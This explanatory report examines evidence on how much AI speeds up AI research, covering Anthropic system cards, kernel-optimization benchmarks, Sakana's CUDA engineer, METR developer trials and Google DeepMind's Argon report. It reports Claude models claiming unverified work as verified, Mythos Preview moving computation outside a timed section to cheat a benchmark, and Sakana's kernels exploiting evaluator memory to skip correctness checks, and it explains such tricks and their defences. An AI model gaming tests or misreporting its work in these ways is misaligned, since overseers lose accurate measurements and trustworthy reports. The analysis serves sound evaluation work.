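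Anthropic acknowledges that its focus on positive claims introduces some selection bias. People are most likely to report a contribution when their first impression of it is unusually favorable, and such contributions tend to look less impressive on a second examination, even if nobody has exaggerated. Anthropic also did not look for contributions that were underrated at first. A model's suggestion may seem minor in April and turn out by August to have mattered a lot, and a check that starts from claims of major contributions would miss it. The follow-up is therefore good evidence that early claims are unreliable, but poor evidence of how much the model contributed overall.

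Anthropic also doesn't say how many claims there were, who checked them or what any of the contributions was worth, so outsiders have no figure from this exercise to compare with OpenAI's 20%. The finding that the claims shrank supported the company's conclusion that the model hadn't reached the automation threshold in its safety policy. That is a reason for some caution, although a company that only wanted to advertise its model would be unlikely to have published the finding.

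The same system card also examines why Anthropic's models had recently improved faster than before. Anthropic had identified research advances that explained the change, and it interviewed the people behind them, who confirmed that they hadn't had significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the advances are secret. Interviews are probably good at establishing whether a model supplied the main idea, but they are much worse at accounting for dozens of small bits of help, which people may not remember.

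Later system cards address the question with evidence from ordinary use. For the June 2026 card on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic looked at 886 everyday uses of the model by its staff. In 41 of them the model had stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't. In one of these cases, it reported that it had "verified end-to-end" a workflow for producing revenue reports, but it had never run the workflow, which failed as soon as the user tried it. Mythos Preview had made a similar mistake when it described a training run as complete because it had misread the target as the progress so far.

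These errors matter for attribution because the first report of an AI system's success often comes from the system itself. An employee who repeats that report without checking it can start the kind of claim Anthropic later had to correct.

In the June card, Anthropic concludes that AI speeds up its engineering much more than it improves research judgment. In July, the company reached the same overall verdict on Claude Opus 5, finding that the model was not close to replacing its research staff. The weaknesses were smaller by September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, reports that the model takes fewer reckless actions but still exaggerates how complete its work is.

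All of this is consistent with Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which argues that handing work to AI is already speeding up the company's AI development. Many small contributions could produce that speedup without any major discovery.

### A training program that runs 70 times faster

Anthropic has published much larger numbers from a test in which a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. The score is the original training time divided by the fastest time the model achieves with code that passes all the correctness tests. Anthropic equates a speed-up of more than 4x with four to eight hours of human work.

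In June 2026 the company discovered that earlier runs had used whichever type of processor was available, so the scores depended partly on luck. It repeated the test on a single type of processor, with about 30 attempts per model. The table shows the average speed-ups, roughly from the oldest model to the newest. The last column shows how long a 100-minute training run would take with each speed-up.

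| Model | Earlier result, as listed in June | Re-run | Time left of 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 3.0x | 4.0x | 25.3 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.8x | 3.3x | 29.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5x | 6.6x | 15.3 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5x | 16.5x | 6.1 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.1x | 30.8x | 3.3 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3x | 35.5x | 2.8 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.4x | 60.8x | 1.6 minutes |
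| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8x | 50.7x | 2.0 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 32.6x | 3.1 minutes |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 69.6x | 1.4 minutes |

Only the re-run column allows a fair comparison between models. The earlier figures have problems besides the processors. For example, Anthropic lists 42.42x as the published value for Mythos Preview, but that model's system card gives 51.91x, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference in the June card.

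The scores rose from about 4x to about 70x. The last column shows that Opus 4 had already removed three quarters of the running time, which left only 25 minutes for all the later models to reduce. Those minutes were probably much harder to save than the first 75, so the higher scores do reflect greater skill, but doubling a score at the top of the scale saves only a minute or two.

Factors other than skill also affect the scores. Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7, and Anthropic found that it usually judged its result good enough after one round of follow-up improvements and stopped. Its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7. In some attempts, Mythos Preview cheated by moving the calculations into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program, so the timer measured little more than looking up the answer. Anthropic excluded the cheating attempts it caught.

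Even a 70x speedup achieved without cheating doesn't show how much faster Anthropic trains Claude. The same speedup on a production run would cut 100 days to about a day and a half. The model can't achieve that, because experts have already removed most of the waste from production code and the job runs on many specialized chips that have to exchange data. The program in the test is small and, like the code in Anthropic's kernel test, starts out slow. Nobody needs a faster version of it, so the optimization has no use once Anthropic has recorded the score.

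The test therefore measures how well a model can optimize training code when there is plenty left to optimize. OpenAI's 20% measures an effect on software that millions of people were using. A 1% saving in Gemini's training is likewise better evidence of AI's contribution to a developer's work than a 70-fold speed-up in a test.

By September, Anthropic had stopped running this test and others like it on new models. Recent models had beaten the best human results on many of these tests, and the company no longer relied on the tests to decide whether a model had reached its threshold.

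### Tests built from real research problems

Some newer tests more closely resemble researchers' work. Before the release of Mythos Preview, an outside partner gave the model a machine learning problem that the partner's researchers had solved but not published. Mythos Preview found four of the solution's five key insights, and the older Opus 4.6 found two. The partner estimated that an experienced research engineer would have needed several days to a week to come up with, implement and test those four insights.

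The solution was unpublished, so the model presumably couldn't have learned it from its training data. This makes it clearer who had the idea than it is in most deployed results. The test can't show an effect, because the researchers already had all five insights. They warned that the task might be especially easy to automate because it was well defined and gave quick, clear feedback.

Anthropic's own test of this kind, CoBench, uses problems that the company's engineers solved, such as failures in its systems. The model gets the code, logs, documents and internal messages as they stood at an earlier point, and has to find the cause. Another model then grades its answer against the engineers' answer. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

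The result also shows that even a realistic test can be a loose measure of usefulness. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than Opus 5, yet Anthropic's impression was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic says this may be because the newer model ran shorter investigations.

METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release. On a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, the model did markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, though METR thought Anthropic might have trained its models on similar tasks. But it performed below expert level on an open-ended research report and on judging conceptual arguments. METR concluded that current models are especially strong on tasks with a clear, continuous measure of success and plentiful feedback. Companies can also measure AI's contribution most easily on such tasks,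 so the optimizations they publish probably come disproportionately from the work that AI does best.

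## Speed-ups that depend on the test or the baseline

An automatic score lets an AI system try thousands of programs, but the search keeps any program that scores well, even one that skips the work. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI published results with this problem, and outside users noticed it within days.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana built a system that turned PyTorch operations into kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming its chips, and then evolved the kernels for speed, much as AlphaEvolve does. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reported that the company had announced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch.

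The typical result was much smaller. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reports a median speed-up of 1.34x over all 250 tasks of KernelBench, a public benchmark for kernel writing, and 1.52x over the 186 tasks on which the system at least matched PyTorch. Speed-ups of 50x and more came from particular operations.

Users who ran the code got different results. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI found an error in the code and said the large difference between Sakana's own two benchmark runs should have made the team suspicious. Another user found that the system had exploited the way the evaluator handled memory, so that some kernels avoided the correctness check.

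Sakana quickly admitted the problem, credited the user and repaired the evaluator. It was less clear about how often the exploit had worked. Its public statement said "in a number of cases", while the amended paper says "a small percentage of cases". Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the true speed-up would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", as quoted in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That would make the kernels 1.1 to 2 times as fast as PyTorch's.

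Seven months later the company published a stricter benchmark and a newer version of the system. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the new version achieved an average speed-up of 3.13x on 200 of the old KernelBench tasks, but 1.49x without the tasks that had loopholes. The difference shows how much a few fake speed-ups of 50x to 120x can add to an average, though these figures don't correct the February results, because the system and its language models had changed.

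### How a program can pass without doing the work

Suppose a test measures how fast a program can add a million numbers. The evaluator first runs a slow, reliable program, which writes the answer, 4,812, into memory and finishes. The computer marks that memory as free but doesn't erase it. The candidate program then requests space for its own answer and happens to get the same piece of memory. It returns the 4,812 already there without adding anything. The evaluator finds a match and records a correct answer with a running time close to zero.

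*KernelBench v0.1*, an update from Scaling Intelligence Lab, the Stanford group that maintains the benchmark, lists this among the common tricks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related trick, in which a kernel reads the correct answer from outside its own area of memory.

A program can also save its own answer. If the evaluator times it 100 times on the same numbers, the program can add them up once and return the saved total the other 99 times. Using new numbers for each run exposes this, but it doesn't stop a candidate from reading the reliable program's answer, because the reliable program leaves each new answer in memory too. To prevent that, the evaluator has to erase the memory or run the candidate first.

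On some tasks, a program can skip the computation and still pass a sound test. For example, the weights that softmax produces add up to 1, so the average of *n* weights is always 1/*n*, and a program that returns 1/*n* without reading its input is always correct. The early version of KernelBench included operations that reduce to a constant in this way. Returning the constant is a legitimate simplification, but the enormous speed-up isn't evidence of how well the system writes kernels.

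*AccelOpt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler shortcut, proposed by language models that were optimizing kernels for Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. A numerically stable softmax kernel finds the largest number in each row and subtracts it from every number in the row before computing e^*x*, so that e^*x* doesn't become too large for the chip to store. The models, especially OpenAI's gpt-oss, suggested searching only the first tile for the largest number.

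Mathematically, subtracting a different number leaves the weights unchanged, so the shortcut gives the right answer on ordinary random inputs. But if the largest number in the first tile is 3 and a later tile contains 100, the kernel has to compute e^97, or about 10^42, which is too large for a standard 32-bit floating-point number (the limit is about 10^38). The researchers concluded that kernels need more rigorous checks than the usual random-input tests.

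### Catching false speed-ups

More varied inputs catch some of these errors. For example, the ReLU operation replaces negative numbers with zero, so a test that used only negative numbers would pass a program that always returned zero. Zhu and colleagues found that narrow inputs had led KernelBench to overstate the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. The benchmark can now draw its test numbers from several distributions, including some that occasionally produce very large values.

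The hardware limits how fast a valid kernel can run. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. An NVIDIA H100 can do at most about 990 trillion a second in the usual 16-bit format, so the job takes at least 0.14 milliseconds. Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends treating any faster result as an error. The limit also caps the possible speed-up, so if the existing kernel takes 0.2 milliseconds, a valid replacement can be at most about 1.4 times as fast.

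Developers can also have a separate system check the finished code. *KernelArmor* (2026) looked for memory and threading errors in 1,370 CUDA kernels and found that the code around an optimized kernel often accepts inputs the kernel can't safely handle. For example, a kernel that reads numbers eight at a time could run past the end of a list of 1,001. Language models are less reliable as checkers. In Sakana's September paper, Lange and colleagues used them to screen kernels before testing, and the models were right 73% to 82% of the time, which is accurate enough to save chip time but not to replace the test.

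Another safeguard is to score the final program on tasks the agent never had access to during its search, as *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* does.

The crudest tricks are unlikely to survive production use. No reference program runs first and leaves behind an answer for a kernel to copy, and a kernel that returned old data would soon ruin a model's output. Improvements that Google and OpenAI use in production are therefore much less likely to be fake than a high benchmark score. A shortcut like the one in softmax could still go unnoticed for a long time, because the inputs that break it may be rare.

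### One agent against different baselines

Readers can learn little about an AI system from a speed-up over a weak baseline, even if the speed-up was measured honestly. In Sakana's February results, the median kernel for a whole neural network was 1.29 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch but only 0.92 times as fast as PyTorch with its compiler turned on. Critics of AlphaChip similarly accused Google of comparing it with weak alternatives.

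In *KernelShift*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared coding agents with several baselines on kernels for Arm processors. Each agent could compile, test or inspect its code a total of 40 times, and it didn't see the input sizes used for scoring. The table shows the average results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code. The compiler column is derived from the study's published averages.

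| Source of the kernels | Kernels | Speed relative to compiler-optimized code | Speed relative to the source's own optimized code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ncnn, a general library for neural networks | 23 | 11x | 2.57x |
| llama.cpp, software for running language models | 26 | 14x | 1.78x |
| SIMD Loops, a collection of loops from Arm | 24 | 3.3x | 1.56x |
| KleidiAI, Arm's hand-tuned kernels | 6 | 20x | 0.70x |

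The agent improved most over the compiler on the KleidiAI kernels, where it also lost to Arm's engineers. No other agent did better against KleidiAI, and Opus 4.8 beat only two of the six kernels. GLM-5.3 had the best result against ncnn, at 2.74x.

Over all 79 kernels, the agents' speed-ups over the experts' code tended to be smaller where that code was better (a correlation of −0.69). For one llama.cpp operation, which rescales a list of numbers, the expert version was only 1.3 times as fast as simple code, and the typical agent's version was 6 times as fast as the expert's. For llama.cpp's multiplication of compressed matrices, the expert versions were 25 to 29 times as fast as simple code, and the agents reached only 0.57 to 0.69 times the experts' speed. Measured against simple code, however, the agents improved the multiplication more, making it roughly 14 to 20 times as fast, compared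 with about 8 times for the rescaling.

The ncnn code was written for older processor instructions than the agents could use, which may account for part of the 2.74x speed-up. Six kernels are also a small sample of expert work, and the study tested them on a single processor core. But weaker baselines tended to have larger speed-ups among llama.cpp's kernels too, so the pattern doesn't depend on KleidiAI.

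### Why Klarna gained more than Google

AlphaEvolve halved the training time of one of Klarna's largest models but cut Gemini's by only 1%. In Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Klarna's engineers say the search ran for three weeks and tried nearly 6,000 programs. They credit "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried" for the speed-up.

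Gemini's training code was almost certainly much better tuned than Klarna's, but the two searches also had very different scope. Klarna applied AlphaEvolve to a whole training pipeline. The model's quality also improved, so the search probably changed the model rather than only speeding up the same calculations. Google let AlphaEvolve change only the tile sizes of one kernel, which took up about 5% of Gemini's training time, so the search could have saved at most about 5%. The gap between 50% and 1% therefore exaggerates the difference in how well the two companies had tuned their code.

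Companies' descriptions of their own starting code are a poor guide to how much it can be improved. The logistics company FM Logistic improved an "already highly optimized" routing method by 10.4%, which fits the usual pattern of smaller gains on well-optimized code. But Kinaxis, which makes supply-chain software, calls its algorithms "highly mature" and still reports that AlphaEvolve cut their running time by more than 90% on test data. Perhaps its engineers had spent years on accuracy and much less time on speed.

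Leading AI developers should expect small percentage gains in the code they run most, because their engineers have already found most of the large ones. Larger gains are more likely in neglected code, such as the fixed rule OpenAI had been using to split up requests.

Specializing general-purpose code can also speed it up. Huang and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 rewrite 18 llama.cpp kernels for the exact matrix shapes of two language models. The models then processed prompts 1.30 to 1.57 times as fast and generated text 1.04 to 1.10 times as fast, with no loss of accuracy. A leading developer would probably gain less, because running a few models at enormous scale already gives it good reason to specialize its kernels.

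### New chips

Speed-ups on a new chip can be large because engineers have had little time to tune code for it. Zhang and colleagues note in *AccelOpt* that after NVIDIA released the H100 in 2022, attention kernels took about a year to reach 37% of the chip's theoretical maximum speed and another year to approach 85%. If an AI system had produced the better kernel a year earlier, attention would have run about 2.3 times as fast during that year, but the advantage would have disappeared as human experts caught up. Such gains may not last long, although a developer that keeps introducing chips can get them repeatedly.

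The AI system raised 14 kernels from an average of 49% of the theoretical maximum to 61% on the first generation of Amazon's Trainium chip, and from 45% to 59% on the second. These percentages are more informative than speed-ups because they don't depend on how slow the starting code was. On one kernel the system reached 54.6%, while the best of three human versions reached 52.7%. The human versions came from a public tutorial, so they may not be the best that Amazon's engineers can do.

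New chips are also harder for language models, which have been trained on little code for them. *KernelShift* included SME2, a recent set of Arm instructions that multiply matrices in two-dimensional tiles. When agents moved from an older instruction set to SME2 on the same kernels, the speed of their code relative to Arm's own fell by more than half for three of the five models.

The differences between models were large. On one matrix multiplication, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new tiles and reached 0.94 times the speed of the expert kernel. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed with the older style and reached 0.06 and 0.05 times its speed. Giving a smaller OpenAI model Arm's documentation helped somewhat, but mainly because the model went back to the older instructions and made fewer errors. A new chip may allow large improvements that only the strongest models can achieve.

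### A steered agent and FlashAttention-3

Agents can sometimes beat expert code, even after experts have tuned it for years. FlashAttention-3 is a 2024 attention kernel that experts designed for the H100's generation of chips. *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called KernelSeek that averaged 1.13 times FlashAttention-3's speed over 26 test configurations. In the same week and on the same machine, an agent that worked alone, with more built-in tools and reference material than KernelSeek, reached only about half of FlashAttention-3's speed.

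A person helped KernelSeek during this comparison by sending 40 messages. The person wrote no kernel code but often questioned the agent's conclusions. When the agent was at 0.44 times the speed of FlashAttention-3 and tuning one group of configurations, the person asked which configurations were lowering the average. The agent made a table and found that several others were running on a slow backup kernel, at about 0.01 times FlashAttention-3's speed. Fixing this raised the average to 0.96 in four hours. Later, at 1.02, the agent believed it could go no faster. Further questions led it to time the code around the kernel, where it found an unnecessary step. Removing that step raised the average to 1.13.

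The person also asked whether the tests covered the ways people really use the operation. The agent had passed all 40 of its early tests and treated the kernel as finished. After the question, it ran a fuller set of 58 tests, and six failed.

Oliaro and colleagues acknowledge the comparison's limits. They ran each agent only once, and KernelSeek had already spent two days on a kernel for related tests. The agents also ran in different software, and the surviving records don't show which language model KernelSeek used throughout, so a better model could explain some of the gap.

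The margin over experts also depends on the baseline. On a later set of 182 tests, the finished kernel was 1.16 times as fast as FlashAttention-3 on average but slower on 47. Compared with the fastest available kernel for each test, including NVIDIA's own, it was 1.10 times as fast. On NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, the same change of baseline reduced a second kernel's speed-up from 1.46x to 1.07x.

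It is unclear how much credit the person deserves. The agent wrote all the code and had the tools to make every decisive measurement earlier. But the person used their experience with computer systems to decide which measurements to ask for. The researchers have since turned the recurring questions into a list for the agent to ask itself, but they haven't tested whether the list can replace a person.

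Other agents have needed less help. Oliaro and colleagues cite AVO, an agent that explored more than 500 directions over seven days and beat FlashAttention-4, the version for Blackwell chips, by up to 10.5%. The unsteered agent in their own comparison may therefore have done poorly more because of its design than because no person guided it.

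## Everyday assistance and lab-wide measurements

A kernel speedup can be measured by comparing the old and new running times, but most of the help that AI gives inside an AI company has no such before-and-after comparison. AI writes over 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), and it's safe to assume that nobody timed most of this code against a version people would have written.

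Researchers can still test whether programmers finish sooner with AI than without it. A company can also check whether its models are improving faster than they used to. METR and Anthropic have tried the first approach and Google DeepMind the second, and their results are hard to reconcile.

### Where the help gets lost

One difficulty is that people change what they work on once some tasks take less time. Say a researcher used to spend her 40-hour week on four 8-hour analyses and two 4-hour dashboards. AI doesn't speed up the analyses, but it cuts each dashboard to half an hour. The same work would now take her 33 hours, a speed-up of 40/33, or 1.21.

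Instead she keeps working 40 hours and makes 16 dashboards. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 32 + 64 = 96 hours, so the speed-up looks like 2.4. Both calculations are correct, but she would never have spent 64 hours on dashboards, so most of the extra ones are worth less to her than the time they would have taken without AI. Her real gain is somewhere between 1.21 and 2.4, but a log of her working hours isn't enough to work out where.

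Time saved in one step may also become waiting time at the next. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, identifies code review as the next bottleneck. If a team writes 10 changes a week and its reviewers can check 12, an AI system that triples the writing to 30 raises the team's output by only 20%, and the review backlog grows by 18 changes a week. The company can hand some of the checking to another model. In Google's coding product Antigravity, for example, one Gemini model plans and reviews while a cheaper one writes and tests. But if a person still has to approve each change, that approval becomes the new bottleneck.

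Outside computing, the slow step is often physical. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the lab. AI researchers face a similar limit because their experiments run on clusters of chips. A researcher may have the code for an experiment ready in an hour instead of a day, but if the experiment needs a week of computing time and there's a queue, her result arrives less than a day sooner.

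### Work that nobody would have done

Some of the work people do with AI is work they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic tried to find out how common this is among its own staff in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). In August 2025 it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and looked at how its staff used Claude Code.

On average, the respondents said they used Claude in about 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They estimated that a year earlier those figures were 28% and 20%. They also said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. This included nice-to-have dashboards, small fixes people had been putting off, and exploratory work that would have taken too long by hand.

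A rough calculation shows how much that last figure matters. If 60% of the work involves Claude and 27% of that is new, then about 16% of all the work is new. A 50% gain in productivity turns 100 units of output into 150, of which 16%, or about 24 units, would be work that people would have skipped. The other 126 units are work they would have wanted done anyway. About half of the reported gain would then consist of tasks that hadn't been worth anyone's time before. (This treats shares of work as shares of output, which the survey doesn't establish.)

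That half still matters. Most small repairs save only a few minutes each, but an exploratory experiment can occasionally turn up something important, and researchers who can try more ideas will presumably find more good ones. The new work therefore probably includes both the least valuable things Claude did at Anthropic and a few of the most valuable. An average doesn't show this range. Neither does a list of optimizations, which would include a lucky experiment only if somebody later traced the result back to it.

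The survey also showed that work done with Claude still needed a lot of supervision in 2025. More than half of the respondents said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to it.

### METR's trials

All of Anthropic's percentages come from people's impressions of their own work, and METR had already found how wrong such impressions can be. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a randomized trial with 16 developers. They supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

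The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The developers lost time partly because they had to prompt the models, wait for them and check the results, and then accepted fewer than half of the suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that a model had less to add. Waiting for a model may feel like less effort than typing, which would help explain why nobody noticed the lost time.

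The trial is outdated as a measurement of AI's usefulness, because its models are nearly two years old and far weaker than current ones, and people now often hand over whole tasks to agents. The finding about self-assessment is less dated, since it concerns people more than models. Anthropic's staff had later tools and did different work, so they may not have been wrong by the same amount. But a reported gain of 50% could easily be much too high, and nobody can correct it without an experiment.

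METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and reported on it in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). The table shows how AI changed the time per task in each group.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
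| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither result of the follow-up rules out the possibility that AI saved no time. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because by then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made developers more selective.

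This kind of selection can hide most of an effect. If a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time for four of them and save 5% on the other six, the average saving is 23%. But if she submits only those last six, because she doesn't mind doing them without AI, even a perfectly run experiment will measure a saving of 5%.

Agents also made working time harder to measure, because a developer who has an agent working on one task while she does something else may not know how many hours to record for either. METR concluded that the data were only weak evidence about the size of the speed-up and began changing the design. Paying people more would help, as would assigning whole weeks or projects to one condition instead of single tasks, but either change would make an already expensive experiment more expensive. The models also change during the trial.

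### What Google DeepMind measured

A company can avoid most of these difficulties by measuring only its overall progress. It then doesn't need to know who did what, which tasks people held back, or how anyone felt about it. If AI makes research much faster, the company's models should start to improve faster.

Google DeepMind made this check for the release of Gemini 4 Argon. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that some components of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved.

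The main evidence for the first finding is Google DeepMind's internal capability index, which combines the results of many tests to place models from different years on one scale. The index had been rising at a steady rate. If AI had begun to speed up the whole process of building models, the index should have started rising faster. The assessment also drew on interviews with senior staff, who can judge better than individual programmers whether whole projects finish sooner. However, METR's results are a good reason not to rely on anyone's impression of how much sooner they finish.

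The coding figures changed much more than the index. The News International reports that the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement (around 75%) rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. But about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person. The share that agents made largely by themselves rose from 7.5% to 11.9%.

The proportion of changes in which AI did most of the work doubled in five months, while the proportion that people could more or less leave alone grew by only 4.4 percentage points. If skilled people's attention is the scarce resource, the second figure matters more. An engineer who has to correct an agent four times may still save time, but the change can't go ahead while she's busy with something else.

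OpenAI has also published figures on work that agents do without help. DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, cites an internal OpenAI study of research and development tasks that take people two to four hours. The estimated share that agents could complete on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026.

How much time this saves a researcher depends on how much time a failed attempt wastes. Suppose a task takes her three hours and she needs 15 minutes to check an agent's attempt. At a success rate of 23%, handing the task over first takes her 0.25 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.56 hours on average, a saving of about 15%. At 46%, it takes her 1.87 hours, a saving of about 38%. These savings are large, but they never appear on a list of optimizations. They hold only if she spots every failure, and they apply only to tasks of this type, so the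 effect on the lab's overall pace would be smaller.

### Argon's score above the trend

Argon scored above the steady trend on the index. Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment, not to AI doing the research.

Independent test results make the explanation about computing power fairly plausible. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that Argon was Google's first proprietary model above the smaller Flash class in over seven months. Argon scored 53 on the company's index, compared with 30 for the last such model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but it led a recent Flash model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, by only 12 points. If the latest points on Google's internal trend came from Flash models, a larger model could land above the trend line because of its size alone.

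Argon also used a lot of computing power on the test, averaging 62,000 tokens per task. That is more than twice as many as GPT-6 Astra, which got the same score. Models usually do better when they can reason for longer, so part of Argon's high score may reflect the length of its answers. Google's index is a different one and may treat answer length differently.

Extra computing power may not explain the whole gap. To show that it does, Google would need to estimate how many points the extra chips should have added and compare that with how far the model landed above the trend. If the model landed 6 points above the trend and the extra computing power would normally add 4 to 8, AI's contribution could be anywhere from nothing to 2 points. Only Google has the figures for this calculation.

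### Can a straight line hide a speed-up?

The steady trend doesn't rule out a growing contribution from AI, because harder problems may have offset it. In a hypothetical case, a lab needed 100 units of research last year to raise its index by 10 points, and its people and chips supplied exactly 100. This year the easy improvements are gone, so another 10 points take 150 units. The lab has grown, but its people and chips supply only 120. If AI makes each unit 1.25 times as productive, the lab gets 120 × 1.25 = 150 units and gains 10 points again, which keeps the trend steady. Without AI, it would have gained only 8 points.

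This is plausible because leading developers have greatly increased their spending on chips and staff, and the index's steady trend suggests that much of the increase went into overcoming harder problems. AI assistance could be just one more input that helps keep the index on that trend.

The idea is also suspiciously convenient, because it can explain away any trend that fails to bend. But it does make predictions. If AI is supplying a growing part of the research, a lab whose budget stops growing should keep up its old pace for longer than labs could in the past. And if the help from AI keeps growing as fast as Google's coding figures suggest, the difficulty is unlikely to keep growing at exactly the same rate, so the line should eventually bend upward. If it's still straight in two years, even with agents doing most of the work unaided, the simpler explanation would be that the work they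 took over wasn't what limited progress.

The line might also be straight because the effect is too small to see. Suppose that coding takes up 20% of the time in a research project and AI doubles its speed. By Amdahl's law, the project takes 10% less time, so the lab's pace rises by about 11%. If the index normally rises by 2 points a month, the faster pace adds only about 1.3 extra points in half a year. Nobody could detect that difference if individual models typically score up to 3 points above or below the trend. A doubled pace would add 12 extra points in the same time, which would be easy to detect.

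Google DeepMind's finding is therefore good evidence against a dramatic acceleration of the size that safety frameworks mainly address, but it does little to rule out one of 10% or even 20%.

The index also lags behind the research. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has run Google DeepMind since August 2026, says that at least a year of research goes into each generation of Gemini. Much of the work behind Argon must therefore date from 2025 and early 2026, when Google's coders used AI far less than they did by September. The index can't yet show much of what happened after that.

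### Kavukcuoglu's explanation

In a Financial Times interview on November 29, Kavukcuoglu gave a different impression from the safety report. He credited recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, with a good part of the lab's recent progress. The News International reports that he called it a major factor, while the Financial Times's own headline, as listed in Techkoll's *Deepmind-chefen säger att AI:ns självförbättring ligger bakom Googles senaste språng* (2026), attributes the recent leap to self-improvement without qualification.

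Kavukcuoglu, who has access to information that no outsider has, said in a Google DeepMind podcast ten days earlier that AI agents now control part of the computing power for Gemini research and use it to run experiments on their own. He expects that part to grow. He also called Gemini one of the most important tools for building the next Gemini, but acknowledged that the lab hasn't reached a complete loop, in which AI carries out the whole process and each new model starts the next round.

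But as Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) points out, Google disclosed neither how much computing power the agents control nor how much of the recent gains came from automation. The statement is an informed judgment by the person in charge, not a published measurement. Even the share of computing power wouldn't show how much the agents contributed. They might use 20% of the chips and find half of the improvements, or they might mostly rerun variations that people would have considered a waste of time. A more useful figure would be the number of changes in the finished model that began with an agent's experiment.

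The faster release schedule is also weak evidence. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and mid-November, but according to DeepTech深科技, several teams work on different generations in parallel, and Google's internal models were far ahead of its public ones before Argon came out. Some of the sudden progress therefore came from Google releasing advances it had already made. Kavukcuoglu also said that the team had chosen the successful research directions six or seven months earlier, around April or May. People made those choices when AI's share of Google's coding was about half what it is now, although agents may have done much of the work since then.

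Kavukcuoglu's view and the safety report don't necessarily conflict. The News International describes self-improvement broadly, as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and enhance later models. By that definition, AI could be a major factor in almost everything the lab does while the pace of progress stays the same. The safety report covers the narrower question of whether progress had accelerated. Three of the four models also came out after Argon, so Kavukcuoglu may have had newer results in mind.

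Google DeepMind's explanation for Argon's score and Kavukcuoglu's explanation for the recent gains could partly refer to the same thing. DeepTech深科技 mentions reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had become closely involved in AI development and pushed for more resources for recursive self-improvement. In a safety report, a decision to provide those resources could count as organizational investment. If that investment paid for agents that ran useful experiments, the two explanations would overlap.

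The difference in audience may also explain some of the contrast. An executive who wants to show that the company has caught up has reason to emphasize self-improvement, while a company that reports a serious acceleration in a safety report may have to take extra precautions. Each statement is a little less convincing because it matched the speaker's incentives.

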